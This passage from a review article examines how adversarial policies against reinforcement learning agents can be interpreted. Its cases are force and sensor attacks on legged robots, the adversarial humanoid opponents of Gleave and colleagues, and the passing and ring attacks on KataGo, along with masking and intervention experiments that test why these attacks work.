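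The smooth curves for ANYmal may therefore come partly from the robot's own motion and partly from a separate limit on how fast the adversary's signals can change. In the attacks on the competition-winning controller, Shi and colleagues allowed each signal to change by at most a tenth of its maximum per 0.02-second step, so a swing from one extreme to the other takes at least 0.4 seconds, whatever the adversary's weights.

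Whether smoothing makes an attack more realistic depends on what the adversary controls. Shi and colleagues compared the robot's orientation estimate with motion-capture measurements as it walked across a flat indoor floor. The errors peaked at almost 3 degrees and did not often change sign, so a smooth false orientation resembles them more closely than a bang-bang one. An attack that combined orientation errors of up to 3 degrees with altered commands destabilised the controller both in simulation and on the real robot. It failed in both when the orientation errors stayed within 2 degrees. The motion-capture comparison covers only orientation, however. Real pushes can start and stop abruptly, as in a kick or a collision, so a smooth force is not obviously more realistic.

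Smoothing has mixed effects on readability. An observer can summarise a single-component bang-bang signal as a list of reversal times, and then only has to find out what triggers the reversals. With a smooth signal, the observer must also explain why the strength varies. But a low Lipschitz constant makes a few snapshots more informative, because the adversary must apply similar forces in similar states. Shi and colleagues did not test either effect, but they showed that smooth and bang-bang attacks both made the same controller fail. An observer's description of the attack therefore depends partly on the penalty, even when the victim stays the same.

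### Turning the robot towards the stairs

The most strategic-looking behaviour appeared in simulation, when an adversary that could observe the terrain attacked the competition-winning controller near stairs. It first turned the robot towards the edge of the stairs, then made it fall. On flat ground the adversary attacked at once, without turning the robot.

A person could state this strategy in one sentence and carry it out. It is also better supported than the pendulum rule, because the turn appeared where it would help the adversary and was absent on flat ground, where it would not. The adversary could easily produce the turn because it could change the commanded turning speed by up to 0.5 radians per second, enough for a quarter turn in about three seconds.

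The evidence is an illustrated example, with no count of how often the adversary turned the robot. The cause is also unclear. The adversary may use its view of the stairs to plan the turn, or it may apply the same forces on any terrain, with the uneven ground changing how the robot responds. Feeding the adversary a flat terrain scan while the robot stands near real stairs would distinguish these explanations. If the turn disappeared, the adversary was relying on its view of the stairs.

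### A weakness planted in training

A plot of forces is easier to judge when the victim's weakness is known beforehand. Shi and colleagues created such a case by restricting the blind controller's training. Developers usually train walking robots with domain randomisation, which randomly varies the simulated conditions and includes random pushes. Here, the researchers allowed only pushes within 45 degrees of the robot's forward-backward axis, which left out the half of all horizontal directions that lie to the left and right.

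They then measured the weakness without an adversary by finding the smallest constant push in each direction that made the robot fall. As expected, the controller was vulnerable to sideways pushes. Next they trained an adversary, which toppled the robot with pushes on one side. (The text describes these as pushes from the left, and the figure caption as pushes towards the left.) After further training against this adversary, the controller resisted such pushes better but remained vulnerable on the other side. A second adversary found that weakness, and after another round of training the controller resisted pushes from both sides better than before.

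An independent measurement thus confirmed the weakness that the plotted forces indicated, a check that few other plots of learned disturbances have. The result also goes further than the earlier one-sided experiment, in which the researchers stopped the first adversary from pushing in one of the two directions. They describe no such restriction here, yet the first adversary still exposed only half of the gap. They note that their method tends to settle on one attack strategy per run. When they changed the reward weights, other adversaries made the robot's body hit a front leg or overloaded a knee motor.

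An observer could have learned more than the first plot showed by using the robot's symmetry. ANYmal's left and right sides are nearly mirror images, so a weakness on one side is a good reason to test the other. That inference requires knowledge of the robot's body and training, which can't be read from the adversary's forces.

The test was also easy to interpret because the planted weakness was a direction and the adversary outputs a direction, so the arrows showed the weakness. A weakness that depends on timing, such as one that exists only briefly after a foot lands, would not be visible in the arrows unless someone also recorded the robot's gait.

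### What the adversary pays for

Other researchers control the size or number of the attacks by charging the adversary for them, and the form of the charge affects the plots. Long, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning H-Infinity Locomotion Control*, trained a network, which they call a disturber, to apply a three-dimensional force to a simulated four-legged robot. Its reward at each step is

$$C - \eta\,\|d\|,$$

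where $C$ measures the robot's errors in following commands, keeping its orientation and holding its height, $d$ is the force and $\eta$ is the price per unit of force. They wanted pushes that bring the robot close to failure while still letting it recover. The adversary of Shi and colleagues, by contrast, earns the most when the robot falls, so the two should push differently even against the same controller.

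The penalty also differs from the one in the worked example, which grew with the square of the force. Suppose a push of size $d$ raises the robot's cost by $gd$. With a squared penalty, the adversary maximises $gd - \gamma^2 d^2$, so the best push is $d = g/(2\gamma^2)$, which is small in robust states and larger in vulnerable ones. With the linear penalty of Long and colleagues, it maximises $(g - \eta)d$, so the best push is zero when $g$ is below $\eta$ and as large as the limit allows when $g$ is above it. A trained adversary may switch less abruptly, because real costs do not grow in exact proportion to the force. Still, a plot in which long quiet stretches alternate with strong pushes may reflect the penalty as much as the robot's vulnerabilities.

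*Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2025), an early version of *Keep on Going*, uses such a threshold deliberately. Its adversary alters a Unitree G1 humanoid's observations and motor commands, and sets a switch $b_t$ to 1 (attack) or 0 (no attack) at each step. Each attacked step carries a fixed penalty $\lambda$, whatever the size of the alteration, so an optimal adversary attacks only where the attack, including its later effects, is worth more than $\lambda$. The switch is easier to interpret than a force because a plot of it marks the moments when the adversary has learned that attacking gains it the most.

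Zhang, Cao and colleagues plot an example in which the robot walks across flat ground towards a staircase. The adversary does nothing on the flat part, attacks for a few steps as the robot prepares to climb, and the robot falls. The adversary also attacked a larger share of steps on difficult terrain than on flat ground, and a larger share when the robot imitated dancing than when it imitated simple walking. They conclude that the adversary can distinguish vulnerable states from stable ones.

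The timing fits that conclusion, and the transition to stairs is a plausible weak point. A stronger test would be to move the same few attacks to other moments of the walk and see whether the robot still falls. The plot of the switch shows only when the adversary acts, so anyone copying the attack would still need to know which readings and commands to alter, and how.

### Heatmaps and the victim's movement

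A plot of altered sensor readings has to show many signals at once. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses heatmaps to plot attacks on simulated Aliengo and ANYmal robots, with sensor dimensions on one axis and time on the other. The learned attack concentrates its changes on certain parts of the observation, while a comparison method borrowed from attacks on image classifiers spreads them more evenly.

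A regular rhythm in such a heatmap would be weak evidence that the adversary exploits a particular phase of the step. A walking robot returns to nearly the same state at every stride, so almost any adversary that responds to the state will produce a signal with the same period. Shifting the attack by half a stride would give stronger evidence. If the altered readings did as much damage after the shift, the timing would not matter.

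The same paper shows image sequences of the two robots at 0.1-second intervals. ANYmal starts to lose balance after about 1.2 seconds and collapses by 1.5 seconds, while Aliengo becomes unstable at about 1.5 seconds. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025) plots a walking robot's body height and the speeds of its front-left and front-right calves. These curves repeat regularly during normal walking but swing more and more widely under the learned attack until the robot falls. Such plots help locate the moment of failure, but they describe the victim's movement, and quite different disturbances could produce the same collapse.

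*Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Nguyen et al., 2026) shows a learned disturbance through its effect on the victim. The disturbance can push a simulated quadruped's torso at any point and in any direction with up to 50 newtons, and the paper plots the paths the robot takes and the places where it fails. A few arrows would hardly summarise this adversary, because it chooses where to push as well as how hard and in which direction. In the paper's formulation, the disturbance also reacts to the control input the robot has just chosen, so a complete description would have to include the robot's action as well as its state.

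Their method trains a function $Q(x, u, d)$, which the early pictures of the pendulum lacked. For a state $x$, a control input $u$ and a disturbance $d$, it estimates how far from failure the robot can stay from then on if the disturbance remains as harmful as possible. Comparing $Q(x, u, d)$ with $Q(x, u, -d)$ would measure how much less effective the opposite push is at every step of a run, not only in selected snapshots. Since $Q$ is a learned estimate, it would still be necessary to check some of the reversed pushes by replaying them in the simulator.

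## Recorded behaviour of adversarial opponents

An adversary that plays against its victim has a body or pieces of its own, so people can watch it and compare its play with ordinary play. In videos, simulated humanoid adversaries seem to thrash about at random, while game records show that the best-known adversary in Go follows a plan that an expert player can divide into stages.

### Fallen blockers and goalkeepers

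Gleave and colleagues attacked victims in four simulated games. A team at OpenAI had trained the victims by self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against earlier versions of its opponent. In You Shall Not Pass, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout. Sumo Humans is a wrestling match between two humanoids in a round arena, and Sumo Ants is the same match between two four-legged robots. Each player observes the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints.

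The adversaries started from random weights and trained for a small fraction of the victims' training time. Their only reward came at the end of a game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Unlike the bonuses that Shi and colleagues gave for shaking a robot, this reward did not favour any particular way of winning.

In You Shall Not Pass, the adversarial blocker falls over and never stands up, but wins 86% of games. The normal blocker, which chases the runner and tries to obstruct it, wins 47%. According to Gleave's summary, *Physically realistic attacks on deep reinforcement learning* (2020), the adversary doesn't touch the runner. The adversarial goalkeeper in Kick and Defend also lies on the ground, with its limbs contorted, and doesn't try to block the ball.

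Others who repeated the experiments describe much the same behaviour. Weights & Biases' *Adversarial Policies in Multi-Agent Settings* describes a blocker that curls up into a ball while the runner stumbles, and a kicker that hesitates, runs out of time, falls on the way to the ball or misses it. The Safe RL Team's *Adversarial Agents in multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports new adversaries that won 71% of games as blockers and 81% as goalkeepers. Neither group found a rule in the adversaries' movements.

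Gleave and colleagues tested whether a fallen opponent is enough to confuse the victim, using one policy that takes random actions and another that exerts no control. In You Shall Not Pass, both won less than 1% of games, although Gleave told Filan that the random policy looks quite similar to the adversary. "Lie down and flail" fairly describes what the adversary appears to do, but a player who followed that description would almost never stop the runner. In Kick and Defend, the same two opponents won 30% to 50% of games because the goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score, so some of the fallen goalkeeper's success there needs no skill.

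Gleave told Filan that his best guess is that the victims learned to rely on cues that are useful against normal opponents but easy to exaggerate. A kicker might use the direction a goalkeeper is facing to predict its dive, and step the other way. A goalkeeper with its limbs in an extreme position could then make the kicker take such a large step that it loses its balance. Hiding the adversary's position from the victim removes most of the effect, which fits this guess but does not identify the cue. He added that he did not think anyone understood the effect well.

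### The kneeling wrestler

A blocker wins whenever the runner fails, so it can adopt any posture, including many that people have no name for. In Sumo Humans, a wrestler that falls over loses at once, which rules out most of these postures. The adversary there learned to kneel in the centre of the arena. People can name this posture and see its use, since a kneeling body is hard to topple and the centre is far from the edge.

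The kneeling adversary won 88% of games against one victim, mostly because the victim fell over while trying to tackle it. It won 62% and 45% against the other two, less than the normal opponents did. These wins depend on a rule change by Gleave and colleagues, who counted it as a loss when a wrestler fell before its opponent touched it. OpenAI's version counted this as a draw.

The word "kneeling" mostly describes how the adversary avoids losing, which the rules forced it to do, and does little to explain why the victims fall. The random and lifeless opponents can't show whether kneeling alone makes victims fall, because they fall over and lose. A better comparison would be a wrestler scripted to kneel and do nothing else, but Gleave and colleagues report no such test. Kneeling may not be enough. In the videos that Weights & Biases describes, the wrestlers also lean back and flail their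 arms. The Safe RL Team's adversaries knelt too, but won only 70%, 12% and 36% against the same three victims. Either the details of the posture and arm movements matter a great deal, or the two experiments differed in some other way.

In Sumo Ants, the attack mostly failed. Gleave and colleagues suggest this is because the ant's body gives the adversary fewer joint position values with which to confuse the victim, 15 instead of 24. Gleave acknowledged to Filan that ants are also harder to knock over because they have four legs.

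The training method also affects how readable an adversary's behaviour is. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Reinforcement Learning with Adversarial Policy*, gave the adversary an extra reward for exploring, in one variant for moving away from situations that its earlier versions had visited. In You Shall Not Pass, this adversary learned to intercept the runner and make it fall, and won 83.91% of games. An adversary they trained with the older method collapsed on the ground and won less often. Both intercepting and collapsing can beat a runner more than four times in five in this game, but only intercepting looks like blocking.

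### KataGo and the early pass

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the 361 points of a grid. Stones never move, but a player can capture a connected group of the opponent's stones and remove it from the board by filling all of its liberties, the empty points next to it. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in succession.

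KataGo combines a neural network, which proposes moves and estimates the chance of winning, with a search of possible continuations. Its strength depends largely on how many positions it examines for each move, called visits. Without search, its newest network played about as well as a top-100 European player. Wang and colleagues estimate that it is superhuman beyond 128 visits.

The adversary uses the same type of network as KataGo, but trains only on games against frozen versions of it. Unlike the humanoid adversaries, it can query KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves. Training started against an older version and moved on to stronger ones as the adversary's win rate rose.

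The first successful adversary was trained with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo's newest network playing without search. *Pass attack*, a page on the project's website, describes how it wins. The adversary takes one corner and scatters weak stones across the rest of the board, which it leaves to KataGo. KataGo could easily capture these stones but passes before it does. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game.

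The scoring rules turn this into a win. Each player scores a point for every stone of its own and for every empty point in areas that touch only its own stones. Suppose that KataGo has 100 stones around an area of 150 empty points, with one stray adversary stone inside, and that the adversary holds the remaining 110 points. The empty area touches both colours, so it counts for nobody. KataGo scores 100 and the adversary 111, enough to win even if KataGo also receives the 6.5 points that compensate White for moving second. Had KataGo first captured the stray stone, it would have won by a huge margin. (The scoring program does remove stray stones from areas whose surrounding groups no attack could capture, but KataGo passes before its area is that secure.)

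In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. When it passed, its network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% and its lead at about 135 points on average, although it was one pass away from losing by about 86 points.

When people finish a game, they normally agree on which stones are doomed and remove them, and under that custom KataGo would have won. One commenter in the online discussion *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs* therefore attributes the adversary's wins to a technicality. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained under these scoring rules, among others, and that they had switched off its options for passing in a more human way. Passing was an error under the rules in use, though it reveals little about KataGo's skill at the rest of the game. A small amount of search was enough to correct the error, since the adversary stopped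 winning once KataGo used 32 or more visits.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether cruder play would do as well, using four simple programs that played random moves, random moves near the edge, a spiral, or a mirror image of KataGo's moves. The edge program won 45% of games as White against KataGo without search, usually because of the 6.5 extra points White receives. None of the programs won more than occasionally as Black, but the trained adversary won with either colour, often by more than 50 points. The simple programs don't take corners, so the test doesn't show whether a player who followed the website's description would win.

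### Luring KataGo into a ring

Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass early and trained a new adversary. According to *Cyclic attack*, another page of their website, they did this to force it to learn "a more interesting attack". The new adversary used 14% as much computing power as KataGo's training. It won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 95.7% of games against KataGo with 4,096 visits. Even with 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. (It played these without the passing rule.)

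Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and expert Go player, analyses one game in the website's *Game analysis*. The adversary plays White and opens poorly, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20 the adversary starts a small group in one quarter of the board. Any good player would consider this group dead, meaning that it cannot avoid capture. Elsewhere the adversary plays close to the edge and leaves the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects that this makes KataGo more willing to ignore later moves in the centre.

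From move 74, the adversary uses its apparently dead stones to help surround KataGo's group in the top left, which loops around and connects to itself in a ring. Surrounding the group takes more than 100 moves, and until move 189 KataGo can still save it with moves that a person who had played for a few months might find. KataGo plays on for another 109 moves after that and loses by 83.5 points.

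The adversary's plan is to get KataGo to form a ring around a small group, surround the ring, and capture it before KataGo defends. The plan also fits games other than the one Pelrine chose. Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary lost and found a ring, or a ring with one stone missing, in every one. In four of them the adversary could have captured the ring but played elsewhere, and in the other six KataGo broke out. Among smaller boards, rings formed only on those at least 12 by 12, and the adversary won only on those sizes. People later learned to use the plan.

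The plan does not make the adversary a good Go player. *Human games* records that a novice co-author beat the ring adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points and the passing adversary by more than 250. The ring adversary ranked at about beginner level over more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. It is target-specific in Casper and colleagues' terms, although it also won a few games against two other strong Go programs.

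### How the ring attack developed

Wang and colleagues also traced how this strategy emerged. About every tenth of the training run, they randomly chose five games against each of four opponents: two older versions of KataGo and the newest version, all without search, and the newest version with 4,096 visits. Their expert looked for patterns in these games.

In the early games, the adversary soon did well against the oldest version of KataGo, but the expert could not find a consistent strategy. KataGo lost large groups in various ways, usually because it misjudged how many liberties they had.

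After about 220 million training steps, the adversary had a visible strategy, though the group it targeted was usually not yet a ring. It got KataGo to build one large group with few liberties and surrounded it with distractions, mostly single stones that KataGo could capture on its next move. KataGo often completed the trap itself by filling one of the group's last two liberties to keep its stones connected. This attack beat the newest version of KataGo without search but almost never beat it with 4,096 visits. It also worked less well against the oldest version, even though that version was weaker. The expert thought this was because the oldest version made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of them happened to save the group.

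The ring became the usual attack after about 270 million steps. For a long time it failed against KataGo with search, probably because search could find a capture only a move or two away. Towards the end of training, at 545 million steps, the adversary built rings that became impossible to save several moves before the capture, and it began to beat KataGo with search as well. In 25 randomly chosen wins by an older adversary over KataGo with 1,600 visits, the capture came on average 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid losing. When the final adversary played KataGo with 10 million visits, the average was 8.4 moves.

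This history shows the purpose of the attack's stages. The long encirclement keeps the danger beyond the limited number of moves that search looks ahead. Against KataGo without search, a simpler trap was enough. An observer studying the adversary at 100, 220 or 500 million steps would have described it differently each time, and only the description at 500 million would have identified the ring as its main method of attack.

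### Does meaningless play mean no strategy?

The early Go games show why an observer's failure to find a strategy is weak evidence that there isn't one. The adversary was already winning, and some of the weaknesses it exploited, such as KataGo's trouble with liberties, could be described in a sentence. Someone who saw only the first 70 moves of a ring game would call them bad play, because the apparently dead group makes sense only once the ring has formed around it. A humanoid game ends soon after the runner falls, so it has no later stage that could make sense of the earlier movements.

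Not every winning adversary has a hidden strategy. Wang and colleagues ran their simple programs against an older version of KataGo, from about a quarter of the way through its training. Without search, KataGo lost every game to the program that played random moves and passed when passing would win. That program's moves were meaningless, and the weakness lay entirely in KataGo's passing. In the humanoid blocking task, by contrast, a random blocker almost never wins. Comparing an adversary with a random player is therefore more informative than an observer's impression. If the random player does as well, the adversary's movements need little explanation, but if it does much worse, something in those movements must matter, even if nobody can identify it.

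The difference between the cases depends partly on the words observers have for what they see. Go players have names for dead groups, liberties and encirclement, while people have few words for the joint angles of a body on the floor. Football is closer to Go in this respect. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes weaknesses of TiZero, a program that plays simulated football, in terms any fan would understand. For example, its players always sprint, so they defend badly against opponents who run slowly with the ball, and a person could exploit this at once. They also sometimes shoot into their own goal for no apparent reason. This is just as easy to describe, but it is no easier to explain than a runner falling over.

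### What the recordings leave open

Gleave and colleagues trained five humanoid adversaries for each victim and evaluated the best, so the videos show the most successful behaviour but not whether the other four behaved similarly. They also concentrated on adversaries that defend. Gleave told Filan that adversarial kickers had worked less well in early experiments. A kicker has to make the goalkeeper fail and also score, so its behaviour would probably have been easier to interpret, as the sumo wrestler's was.

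The videos also cannot show whether the blocker responds to the runner or just settles into one harmful pose. Replaying the blocker's recorded actions against a runner that starts from a slightly different position would help answer this. If the runner still fell, the attack would be a fixed sequence of movements, which a person could describe without knowing why it works.

The Go records are better evidence because Wang and colleagues chose the games for the training history at random and published some losses. Their website shows ten games against KataGo with 4,096 visits, including two that the adversary lost, although it loses fewer than one such game in twenty. But they relied on their own expert to interpret the games, and they report no check of whether another player would find the same patterns.

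The records do not show that the adversary is planning a ring when it places its small group at move 20. It uses only 600 visits per move, far too few to examine the next 170 moves in any detail, and giving it more visits did not improve its results. The stages are therefore more likely to be behaviours that training rewarded than the result of looking ahead. Removing the small group from the board at move 30 and letting the game continue would test whether the group matters. If rings formed just as often, the description includes a stage that the attack does not need.

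## Experiments that change what the victim sees or may do

Recordings of a fallen blocker and a stumbling runner cannot show that one causes the other. The blocker observes the runner, so some of its movements may be reactions to a runner that is already losing its balance. The runner might also stumble against any unusual opponent. To separate these explanations, an experimenter has to change one part of the game and keep everything else the same.

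Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, use a precise version of this idea. They write each quantity in a run as an equation,

$$X_l = f_l(\mathrm{Pa}_l, U_l),$$

where $\mathrm{Pa}_l$ stands for the quantities that directly influence $X_l$, and $U_l$ for chance. An intervention replaces one or more of these equations and keeps the rest. For example, the opponent position that reaches the runner's network normally equals the true position, and an experimenter can replace it with a constant. The bodies, the physics and the network's weights stay the same, so the altered reading must be responsible for any systematic change in the results.

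Two runs can still differ by chance. According to *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the remedy is to repeat a run with the same chance events and change a single action, so that this action accounts for the whole difference in outcome. Gleave and colleagues instead averaged over chance by counting wins over 1,000 games for each pairing, which gives a standard error of at most 1.6 percentage points.

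### Blinding the runner

Gleave and colleagues tested whether their adversaries win through what the victim sees. In every observation, they replaced the opponent's position with a fixed value, taken from a typical start of a game. This "masked" victim still sensed its own joints and the contact forces on its body. They retrained neither player. In You Shall Not Pass, the blocker won the following shares of games:

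| | Sighted runner | Masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Normal blocker | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial blocker | 86% | 1% |

Masking lowered the runner's win rate against the normal blocker but raised it from 14% to 99% against the adversary. The adversary's body was still just as much in the way, so the adversary must have been winning through what the runner saw. As a physical obstacle, it was no better than a lifeless body, which stops the sighted runner in less than 1% of games. The other games showed a similar but less clear pattern.

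The experiment shows that the attack works through the runner's observations of the opponent's joint positions, but it doesn't identify the cue that misleads the runner, because the mask hides all those positions at once. Masking one limb at a time would help identify the cue, but Gleave and colleagues report no such test.

*Test-time Adversarial Takeover* (2026) applies the same reasoning to an observation adversary. The victim, a policy for a simulated pushing task, receives a camera image and its own position. The adversary steers it by modifying a patch of the image. Changing the position input altered the attack's effect on direction by at most 6%, so the attack works almost entirely through vision.

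### No best runner and no best blocker

The four win rates form a cycle. The adversary beats the sighted runner, the masked runner beats the adversary, the normal blocker beats the masked runner, and the sighted runner narrowly beats the normal blocker. Gleave compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where the best choice depends on the opponent's. Real football and sumo come closer to having a single ranking of players by strength, since professionals reliably beat amateurs. Self-play relies on such a ranking, because without one, beating earlier opponents isn't a sign of general progress.

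The runner's safest plan is to choose at random between the two networks, as in rock-paper-scissors. If it chose secretly before each game, using the sighted network with probability $q$, the normal blocker would win $78 - 31q$ percent of games and the adversary $1 + 85q$ percent. At $q \approx 0.66$ both would win about 57%, whereas the adversary wins 86% against a runner that always uses the sighted network and the normal blocker wins 78% against one that never uses it. The 57% holds only for these two blockers, and an adversary trained against the mixture might do better.

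Gleave and colleagues also note that extra information never harms an ideal decision-maker, which can always ignore it. Observing more of the opponent helps the runner's network in ordinary games, but the network cannot choose to ignore those observations, so they also give an adversary more to exploit.

### What a fixed value can distort

The masked runner always observes its opponent at the starting position, which is usually false. The observation is badly wrong when a normal blocker comes to intercept the runner, and probably less wrong when the adversary has collapsed without reaching it. The conclusion about the adversary still holds, since the two runners differed only in this observation, but the 78% does not measure how well a runner could do without seeing its opponent.

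Measuring that would require a runner trained blind. *Learning Structured Locomotion References for Optimization-Based Whole-Body Control* (2026) describes such a procedure for a legged robot's commands, in which five new controllers train from scratch, each with one group of commands held at a neutral value throughout so that the remaining groups can adapt. Removing a group after training would measure the damage to a controller that had come to rely on it. For the forces at the feet, the neutral value is 125 newtons upwards for each leg on the ground, because zero would take away the robot's support.

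The same difficulty arises in *AlphaExploitem* (2026), which tests a poker program that adapts to its opponent's earlier hands. Hiding those hands from the trained program cut its winnings in Leduc, a simplified form of poker, from 1.10 to 0.54 big blinds per hand against familiar opponents. The paper treats this gap as a lower bound on the value of the history, partly because the masked program still exploited weak opponents more than equilibrium play would. However, the masked program did no better than one trained without any history, and sometimes did worse, in which case the gap overstates the history's value.

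Constants are especially poor substitutes in walking robots because joint readings rise and fall with every stride. In *When Black-Box Robot Policies Fail*, Ziegler, Özen and colleagues (2026) used a substitute that varies with the gait. They gave a simulated four-legged robot faulty sensors, for instance by adding a constant offset to one joint's reading, and left its walking policy unchanged. After identifying a suspect sensor, they replaced its reading with the average healthy reading for that point in the stride or, if the sensor varied little over a stride, estimated the offset and subtracted it. The robot walked successfully in 259 of 640 runs without repair, 429 with repair, and 451 with repair when the experimenters supplied the faulty sensor's identity. These were faults rather than attacks, but the same substitution would test an observation adversary. If restoring one sensor's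 healthy readings keeps the robot walking, the attack depends on that sensor.

Another safeguard is to try several substitutes. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller*, replaced a simulated humanoid's depth image with two constants and an alternating pattern. None of the three changed the controller's action at any of the 252 recorded moments, so the result does not depend on one arbitrary value. The result is narrow, though, because the controller had received a blank depth image throughout and the part of the network that processes depth was inactive.

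Guan and colleagues also erased the controller's memory before every step. It had completed 19 of 21 runs with its memory intact, but without it failed all 21 within 1.3 seconds. This matters for masking because the victims in three of the four games that Gleave and colleagues studied also have a memory. Repeating a constant reading at every step may put that memory into a state that never occurs in normal play, so the mask may disturb more than the reading it replaces.

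### Blinding the adversary

The recordings did not show whether the fallen blocker reacts to the runner or just performs a harmful routine. In a relevant experiment, Bui, Mai and Nguyen (2022, *Imitating Opponent to Win*) set everything the adversary observes about the victim to zero and let the adversary keep playing.

In You Shall Not Pass, hiding the runner from the normal blocker cut its win rate from 38% to 1%, since it cannot intercept a runner it does not see. The win rate of an adversary trained with the method of Gleave and colleagues fell only from 56% to 48%, and that of one trained with a later method fell from 68% to 65%. Most of their success therefore did not depend on watching the runner. When describing these adversaries, it makes sense to look for a posture or a fixed sequence of movements before looking for reactions.

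In Sumo Humans, the win rates of the same two kinds of adversary fell from 22% to 0% and from 36% to 1% when they could not see the victim. The first still avoided losing in 83% of games, more often than when it could see the victim. Staying upright seems to require little information about the victim, but beating it requires some.

The zeros used for blinding may not match any posture that a real opponent takes, so the strange input itself may cause some of the losses. The Kick and Defend results are also hard to trust, because every reported win rate is identical with and without blinding, even for the normal goalkeeper, which would be very unlikely in separately played games. Bui and colleagues' own adversaries lost little when blinded, but they still received a prediction of the victim's next action from a network trained to imitate the victim.

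### Opponents that act at random or not at all

Masking shows that the runner's view of the adversary matters, but any sufficiently odd opponent might have the same effect. Gleave and colleagues tested random and lifeless opponents, which serve as a control because they are strange to the victim but not trained to harm it.

Their failure in You Shall Not Pass is good evidence that strangeness alone does not make the runner fall. They also won less than 1% of games in sumo, but that result is weaker evidence because they fall over there and lose whatever effect they have on their opponent. In Kick and Defend, where they won 30% to 50% of games, strangeness may explain a good deal. The normal goalkeeper won 28% of games in experiments by Bui and colleagues, so a goalkeeper that does nothing may be at least as effective as one that tries to save the ball. This comparison is rough because the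 figures come from different experiments.

The random opponent is an imperfect control because, besides lacking the adversary's purpose, it may take postures that are less extreme or extreme in other ways. A closer control would replay the adversary's own movements in a different order, which would keep the postures but remove their timing. If the runner still fell, the postures would be enough to cause the fall without their original timing.

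Ziegler and colleagues found a similar difference between unusual and harmful inputs in their walking robot. Ranking the sensors by how far their readings strayed from normal identified the faulty one in 8 of 37 cases, while ranking them by how much a simple model of the policy estimated they contributed to abnormal movements identified it in 27. Repairs guided by the first ranking left the robot walking in 248 of 640 runs, slightly fewer than with no repair.

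### Ants and humanoids

Earlier work on image classifiers had concluded that inputs with more dimensions are easier to attack. The basic reasoning is that if an attacker can shift a network's output by the same amount through each of $d$ readings, the total shift grows in proportion to $d$. Gleave and colleagues expected a similar pattern in their games and compared the two versions of sumo. The humanoid adversary controls 24 of the victim's readings and the ant adversary controls 15, so by this reasoning the humanoid could have 60% more influence. It did win far more often.

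But changing the body changes more than the number of readings. A confused ant may stay on its four legs where a confused humanoid would fall. The adversary's body, the ways it can move, and both players' training histories also change.

The outcome of a match also depends on the players' bodies. Bui and colleagues found that an ant can easily force a draw by jumping to the ground without touching its opponent. Their adversaries and one trained with an earlier method won only 2% or 3% of ant matches, but the victim won about 20%, compared with 44% against a normal opponent. These attacks failed if measured by the adversary's wins but worked rather well if measured by the victim's. The adversary trained with Gleave and colleagues' method did poorly on both measures, so the choice of measure does not fully explain why their attack was weak on ants.

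Comparing ants with humanoids cannot separate the effect of what the victim sees from the effect of a stable body. A cleaner experiment would keep the humanoid body and mask 9 of the victim's 24 readings of its opponent, leaving the adversary in control of 15. Masking all 24 stopped the attack from working in You Shall Not Pass. Training new victims with intermediate numbers of visible joints would show whether vulnerability rises steadily with that number or depends on a few particular joints.

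### Taking away KataGo's early pass

In Go, Wang and colleagues tested a much more specific explanation, that the passing adversary won because its victim, KataGo, passed. KataGo did pass and lose, but it might have lost even without passing. They therefore changed the program so that, after its usual calculation, it could pass only if all its remaining legal moves lay inside territory that the opponent could never take. They also barred it from playing inside that territory, where it might destroy its own position.

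With the rule in place, the passing adversary, which had won almost every game against KataGo without search, lost all 1,000 games in one evaluation and all 1,600 in another. The rule barely affected ordinary play, since the restricted program won 456 of 1,000 games against the original without search and 461 of 1,000 when both searched 2,048 positions per move. The adversary's wins therefore depended on the early pass. This is a stronger result than masking gave for the humanoids, because it isolates one action. The rule does not correct the network's mistaken estimate of the score, which led to the pass.

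The rule also created a weakness in positions known as seki, where groups of both colours stand next to each other and whoever plays there first loses stones. Wang and colleagues show a game in which the original KataGo passes instead of playing in the seki and wins by 8.5 points, while the restricted version, which may not pass, plays there and loses by 25.5. One of their adversaries learned to set up such positions repeatedly, but it lost to KataGo when the rule was removed. So an attack on the restricted program might reveal a flaw in the intervention instead of one in KataGo. Wang and colleagues checked this for the ring adversary by removing the rule, and the adversary still won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search.

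Restricting a player's options can help it. In *When Actions Disappear*, Kujur (2026) trained adversaries to remove legal actions from agents in poker and small grid games. In a resource-collection game, permanently removing the "up" move improved the victim's results. So an improvement after a restriction does not by itself show that an adversary was exploiting the removed action. The Go result is convincing because the adversary's wins disappeared while ordinary play hardly changed.

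Kujur's experiments also include a random control that, unlike the random humanoid opponents, is matched to the learned attack. In Leduc poker, the victim averaged −2.32 per hand under learned removal and −1.03 under random removal in the same number of situations. The difference must therefore come from which situations the adversary chose.

### Attacks written from a description

The passing rule tests whether one action is necessary for the attack. One can also test whether a description of the attack is sufficient by writing a program that follows it. If "scatter stones near the edge and pass when ahead" captured the passing adversary's strategy, such a program should win about as often as the adversary.

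Wang and colleagues wrote their four simple programs with the trained adversary's behaviour in mind. All four pass when passing wins the game, so they include the adversary's final step.

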